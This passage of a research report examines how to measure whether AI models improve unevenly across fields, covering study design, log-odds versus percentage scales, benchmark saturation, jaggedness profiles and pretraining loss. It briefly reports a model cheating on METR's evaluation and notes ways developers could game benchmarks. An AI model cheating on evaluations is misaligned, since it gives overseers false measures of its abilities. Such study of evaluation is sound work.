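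Withholding data is also a poor match for neglect because Marosi and Antal removed nearly all practice at a skill, whereas a frontier model that never practises law during reinforcement learning has still read a great deal of law during pretraining. It may be more like the models that had learned a skill before the researchers removed it. Those recovered much faster than models that had never learned the skill, which in chess needed 5 to 20 times as much data. Bringing out a neglected skill in a frontier model could therefore take even less data, but only the model's developer can test this by repeating a training run with one field left out.

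## How could uneven progress be measured properly?

Since outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with one field left out, they could instead test an older and a newer model on the same private tasks in many fields, and see whether the newer one improved most where its developer had worked hardest. Existing studies each do part of this. A full study would also have to settle how to compare gains in different fields, because the choice of scale can affect which gain looks larger.

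### Choosing the fields and the tasks

Researchers should rate the training effort in each field and publish the ratings before they run any model, so that the results can't influence the ratings. Several people could rate each field independently, using evidence from hiring, contracts and technical reports, as in the effort table above. The ratings should cover the period between the two models being compared, because developers keep adding fields. A study also needs many fields with low ratings, such as clerical legal work. Existing studies mostly lack such fields.

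The tasks should come from real work. Researchers could draw occupations at random from a government catalogue and ask people in those jobs what they did last week, which would stop the researchers from favouring tasks that are easy to specify. Some of this work would still be hard to turn into test tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that goals may change while people work on them. Researchers would therefore have to report how much of each field's work they left out. If they dropped half of the management tasks and few of the coding tasks, the comparison would cover most of coding but only the half of management that is easiest to test.

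Researchers shouldn't choose tasks because one of the models failed them. If they kept only the older model's failures, its score would be zero, and any newer model that solved even one task would seem to have improved. They could instead use a third model, left out of the final comparison, to find tasks of suitable difficulty.

Even the topics of the test tasks should stay private until the study is over. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's time-horizon test, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. It argues that a company could raise its result by training on prompts about machine learning and cybersecurity, without seeing the tasks. One or two extra successes would lengthen the measured horizon significantly. Testing a closed model also sends the tasks to its developer, so researchers should test the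 older and newer models at about the same time and use new tasks for the next round.

### Running and grading the models

Models being compared need the same tools. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical change between April and December 2025 came from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models inside them. A study that gave each model the tools of its own time would mix progress in tools with progress in models. It could also exaggerate how much more the models improved at coding than at other work, because programmers got better tools earlier than most other workers. Researchers could run every model once with the same simple tools and once with the best available, and report the two results separately.

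An equal budget is harder to define. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the price per token for a given quality of model fell steeply, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Giving each model the same number of tokens would therefore hold back the newer model, while an unlimited budget would favour it. Testing each model at several spending limits per task would show how much of a gain depends on spending more.

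Evaluators also need to set the scoring rules in advance. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, some of the model's attempts involved cheating. The technology site eWEEK reported in July 2026 that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The gap is at least four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress on METR's usual trend.

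Graders should not know which model produced an answer, or whether a person did. Every field should also use the same kind of grader. If a test suite marks the code and lawyers mark the legal memos, a difference in standards can look like a difference in progress. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' bug fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Experienced programmers should therefore judge the code, as lawyers judge the memos, even though a program could do it more cheaply.

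Such a study would be affordable. With 20 fields, 100 tasks in each, and an older and a newer model from each of two companies, there would be 8,000 answers to grade. If two graders each spent half an hour on every answer, grading would take 8,000 hours and cost $400,000 at $50 an hour. Tasks that take a person weeks would cost far more, because someone would also have to do them for comparison.

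### Which number answers the question

Researchers could analyse the results with a simple regression:

ability(m, d) = a(d) + G(m) + γ × effort(m, d) + error

Here ability is the log odds that model m succeeds at a task in field d. The term a(d) accounts for tasks being easier in some fields than in others, and G(m) is the model's general level, which counts equally in every field. Effort is the total training effort the developer had put into field d by the time it finished model m.

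The coefficient γ is the extra log odds that go with one more unit of effort. If γ is close to zero, models have gained about equally everywhere. If γ is positive and G also rises from the older model to the newer one, the graded claim is right. The narrow claim predicts a positive γ and no rise in G.

However, γ describes where the gains ended up, not what caused them. If training on code improved every field equally, G would rise and γ would be zero, even though the code training caused all of the improvement. Effort that a developer adds equally to all fields would also count toward G.

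Subtracting the older model's results from the newer one's gives an equation for gains, to which researchers can add the two rival explanations:

gain(d) = rise in G + γ × added effort(d) + δ × ease of checking(d) + κ × supply of data(d) + error

Fields that developers target but that lack an automatic check, such as law and medicine, help separate γ from δ, but there are few of them. Suppose researchers test ten targeted and ten untargeted fields, and the gains within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of 0.22, so they could easily miss a true difference of less than about 0.45. If the ratings for effort and ease of checking are correlated at 0.8, the standard error of γ rises to 0.37. Testing four times as many fields would halve the standard error.

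If developers had secretly targeted a fifth of the supposedly untargeted fields as heavily as the targeted ones, the estimate of γ would be a fifth too small.

### Percentage points or log odds?

In an invented example, a newer model improves on an older one in two fields:

| | Targeted field | Untargeted field |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 70% |
| Newer model | 60% | 92% |
| Gain in percentage points | 40 | 22 |
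| Gain in log odds | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Share of failures removed | 50% | 73% |

The targeted field gained almost twice as much in percentage points. The gains are nearly equal in log odds, and the regression would give a rise in G of 1.60 and a γ of only 0.19. The untargeted field did better by the share of failures removed. With 100 tasks in each field, chance would rarely produce a gap of 18 points but could easily produce a gap of 0.19 in log odds. Researchers who chose the scale after seeing the results could therefore support either side.

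Percentage points are the right measure for an employer with 100 tasks of each kind, since the newer model completes 40 more of the targeted tasks and 22 more of the untargeted ones. They are a misleading measure of ability because the untargeted field had only 30 points left to gain. When fields start at different levels, comparing their gains in percentage points makes whichever starts near the middle appear to improve fastest.

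Log odds correct for this, but they mislead when the highest achievable score is below 100%. Suppose 7% of the untargeted field's questions have faulty answers, so a perfect model would score 93%. Out of 93 sound questions, the older model got 70 right and the newer one got 92. That gain of 3.41 in log odds is nearly twice the targeted field's. Log odds also exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 98% to 99% is one more correct answer, but in log odds it counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

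The two tests might also have different slopes, as in the item response models described earlier, so the same rise in ability would add more log odds on one than on the other. Human scores could help calibrate them. If experienced workers beat newcomers by 1 unit of log odds in one field and by 2 in the other, a model's gain of 1 unit represents about half as much progress in the second field as in the first.

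Time horizons don't solve the problem either. Fithian found that among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for models. Two fields could therefore have the same doubling time even if a model was progressing through that range in one field and through a range where difficulty rises faster with task length in the other.

### Easy to measure, easy to train on

Developers can train models on any task that researchers can score easily. Fields with good tests are therefore likely to improve faster than fields without them, and any average over the available tests will overstate progress on everything else. This bias also makes uneven progress harder to study, because the best data will come from the fields that developers target most.

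Expert grading partly solves this problem, because a test needs far fewer grades than training does. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each produces 128,000 answers in a single pass, sixteen times as many as the study above. Experts would need 64,000 hours to grade them at half an hour each. Researchers can therefore measure some abilities that are too expensive for developers to train directly. This advantage shrinks as models learn to grade the way experts do.

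Inventing a new kind of test helps only for a while. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

One reading is that models became much better at unfamiliar problems in eight months. ARC-AGI-3 does not resemble any ordinary job, so a jump in scores would then be good evidence of general progress. The same ability should also help in fields that developers neglect.

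The other reading is that the test had become familiar. Once the puzzles were public, a developer could build thousands of similar ones and score the answers automatically. A model could benefit from practicing on these without having seen the hidden test puzzles. The same model gained the final 30 points when the setup changed, so they probably had little to do with general ability.

The scores fit both readings. Designers could help settle the question by writing games in a quite different style after the newer model had finished training. Researchers would then run that model and one from March on the old and new games, though the new games could be used for this test only once. If the newer model's lead was nearly as large on the new games, most of the improvement was general. If the lead mostly disappeared, practice on similar puzzles would be the more likely explanation.

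### When a test runs out of room

A test saturates when models become too good for it to distinguish them. Lee describes this happening to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

Tests usually saturate first in the strongest fields. If models are nearing the maximum score on coding tests but not on law tests, coding gains will look small and progress will look more even than it is. Very hard tests hide progress in the weakest fields instead, because a model that goes from hopeless to nearly competent at a task still scores zero.

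METR's estimates become more uncertain as models saturate its test. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the test can't set an upper limit on the estimate. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 between 5 and 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

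A test can also rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of improvement. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly change in the price of a given quality of model moved by 0.49 in logarithms, a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark can therefore be wrong about the rate of improvement even if removing suspect questions leaves the ranking intact, which is a defence researchers often give.

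### Practice with the test's format

Developers can raise a score honestly by giving a model practice at the kind of task a test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first posted in 2024, measured the effect. They tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted this equation:

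accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so the coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

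The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before retesting it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the extra training only to copies of older models, and the copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. The second used school science questions and a test of common sense. Newer models had no advantage when scoring compared the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer, but they had a large advantage when the same questions were rewritten as lettered multiple choice. Leaked answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably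 become better at multiple choice. Putting worked examples in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the models already had five for each MMLU and GSM8K question.

Another possible explanation for the mathematics result is that the older models caught up partly by learning the subject, since 600,000 examples teach a model mathematics as well as a format. If so, the newer models may have learned real mathematics from similar data earlier.

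If a developer has trained a model on legal memos, lawyers benefit from the result, but giving the older model the same practice would remove the gain that a study of targeting is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore report the gap between the models both before and after the extra training. The gap before it shows what users have gained, and the gap after it shows what a brief course of practice can't supply. If the newer model's lead in coding disappeared after the extra training but its lead in law remained, targeting would have mostly brought out coding ability that the older model almost had, as a little practice did in the chess models.

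Outsiders can do this with open-weight models but need the developer's help with closed ones. The 56 models also predate the long reinforcement learning used to train today's agents, and brief extra training may not make up for months of it.

### Jaggedness profiles

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed measuring models against the range of human performance. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) subtract the average human score on a task from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person or expert. They suggest limiting z to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation, J, is its jaggedness index. A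 model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of zero.

The worked example uses two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| | AIME, out of 15 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

J fell by 0.6, so Gemini became smoother on these two tests. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, but they show a problem with the method. A perfect AIME score has a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could improve by at most 0.51 in mathematics, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Any substantial rise in the puzzle score would almost certainly have lowered J, however good the newer model was at mathematics. The gain on the puzzles was five times the gain in mathematics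 when measured in standard deviations, but only about one and a half times when measured in log odds.

The cut-off adds to this because once a model is more than three standard deviations above people in coding, further improvement there no longer counts, while improvement in weaker fields still does. J would then fall even if developers were still making their fastest progress in coding.

The human scale is still valuable because it measures gains in law and mathematics in the same unit. It requires many people to do each task, which is feasible for an exam but expensive for a week of management. The value of z also depends on whether the model is compared with the public or with specialists. To answer this report's question, researchers would have to put each field's change in z into the gains regression alongside its effort rating. J alone doesn't show whether a model improved in its weak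 fields because developers targeted them or without any such help.

Morris and colleagues also suggest calculating the index at several stages of training. A developer could then see whether pretraining smooths a model's profile and reinforcement learning makes it more jagged. This would test the link between RLVR and uneven gains more directly than any comparison of finished models.

### GDPx

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis present a benchmark of eleven fields in which they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They argue that a test should not copy the whole economy, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors.

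That is a sensible way to track commercially important progress, but it makes GDPx unsuitable for measuring the effect of targeting. Developers also target commercially valuable fields, so the benchmark probably has very few untargeted ones. Effort would then hardly vary in the regression, making γ almost impossible to estimate. The firm built the tasks with 14 specialised data companies. If some of them also sell training tasks to developers, the benchmark tasks may closely resemble the training tasks.

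The scores can also miss improvement. The best model gets only 12% overall, and nearly every model scores exactly zero in finance and law, so a new model could improve greatly in either field before its score rose. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, some models score low because their safety filters block answers, so a change in a company's policy could look like a change in ability.

GDPx is more useful for comparing companies. Kan and colleagues find that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, and GPT-6 Astra leads clearly in tasks related to AI improving itself. If a model family's strengths and weaknesses changed when the company's priorities did, that would support the contingent explanation.

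### Predicting unseen text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. It is a pretrained model's loss, or log-perplexity, on text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Doing this for every token and averaging the negative logarithms gives

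loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Loss is harder to target than a benchmark because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so buying RL environments can't improve it. But developers also choose their pretraining data, and a model trained on more code will predict code better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data saved more than three times as much computing power as better methods did. Patel and Han compared the models on question-answering tests instead of loss, because loss on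 one fixed dataset would have favoured models whose training data resembled it.

OpenAI has published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) found that the loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

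Gains on benchmark indices have not matched falls in loss. Epoch AI finds that its capability index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Loss barely reflected that change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index rose any faster.

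METR researchers suggested an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures in a note on 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text, but also in how well they use additional output, for instance to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Loss misses this second skill because it measures one prediction at a time, whereas benchmarks let a model write at length. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of output starting in 2024, and mainly in prediction in 2026.

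The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and it requires a coincidence. If better prediction helps on benchmarks at all, progress in using output must have slowed at about the time prediction improved, or the indices would have risen faster. A forum user, gw (2026), explains the fall in loss itself more simply in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had never stalled.

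The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which developers have been weighting more heavily in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested whether this matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models and text written after their training ended. The type of text, whether code, web pages or other material, made little difference to the main results. This is mild evidence that pretraining gains are broad, but the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models predict almost any text better. OpenAI's test set may also be a special case, since it comes from the company's own code.

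Ivanov also found that among models with the same loss, Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the pace at the open-weight frontier. So roughly half of the measured progress came from something other than better prediction, probably mostly post-training. Developers choose what a model trains on most deliberately at that stage, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the gain was confined to the fields they chose.

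Researchers could measure loss separately on recent legal memos, medical notes, code and business correspondence. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so researchers would have to convert each field's gain into a common unit, such as the increase in training compute that would produce the same fall in loss. If models improved as much on legal text as on code by that measure, any remaining lead in coding tasks would probably come from post-training.

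Lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers, however. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the measure can favour a more confident but less accurate model. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% has a loss of 0.67. A model that gives it 99% on nine questions out of ten and 1% on the tenth has a lower loss, 0.47, although it gets the tenth question wrong. Fields in which people write little down would also be hard to cover. A manager's emails may record that a project was cancelled but not why, and a model could learn to predict such emails without learning when to cancel a project.
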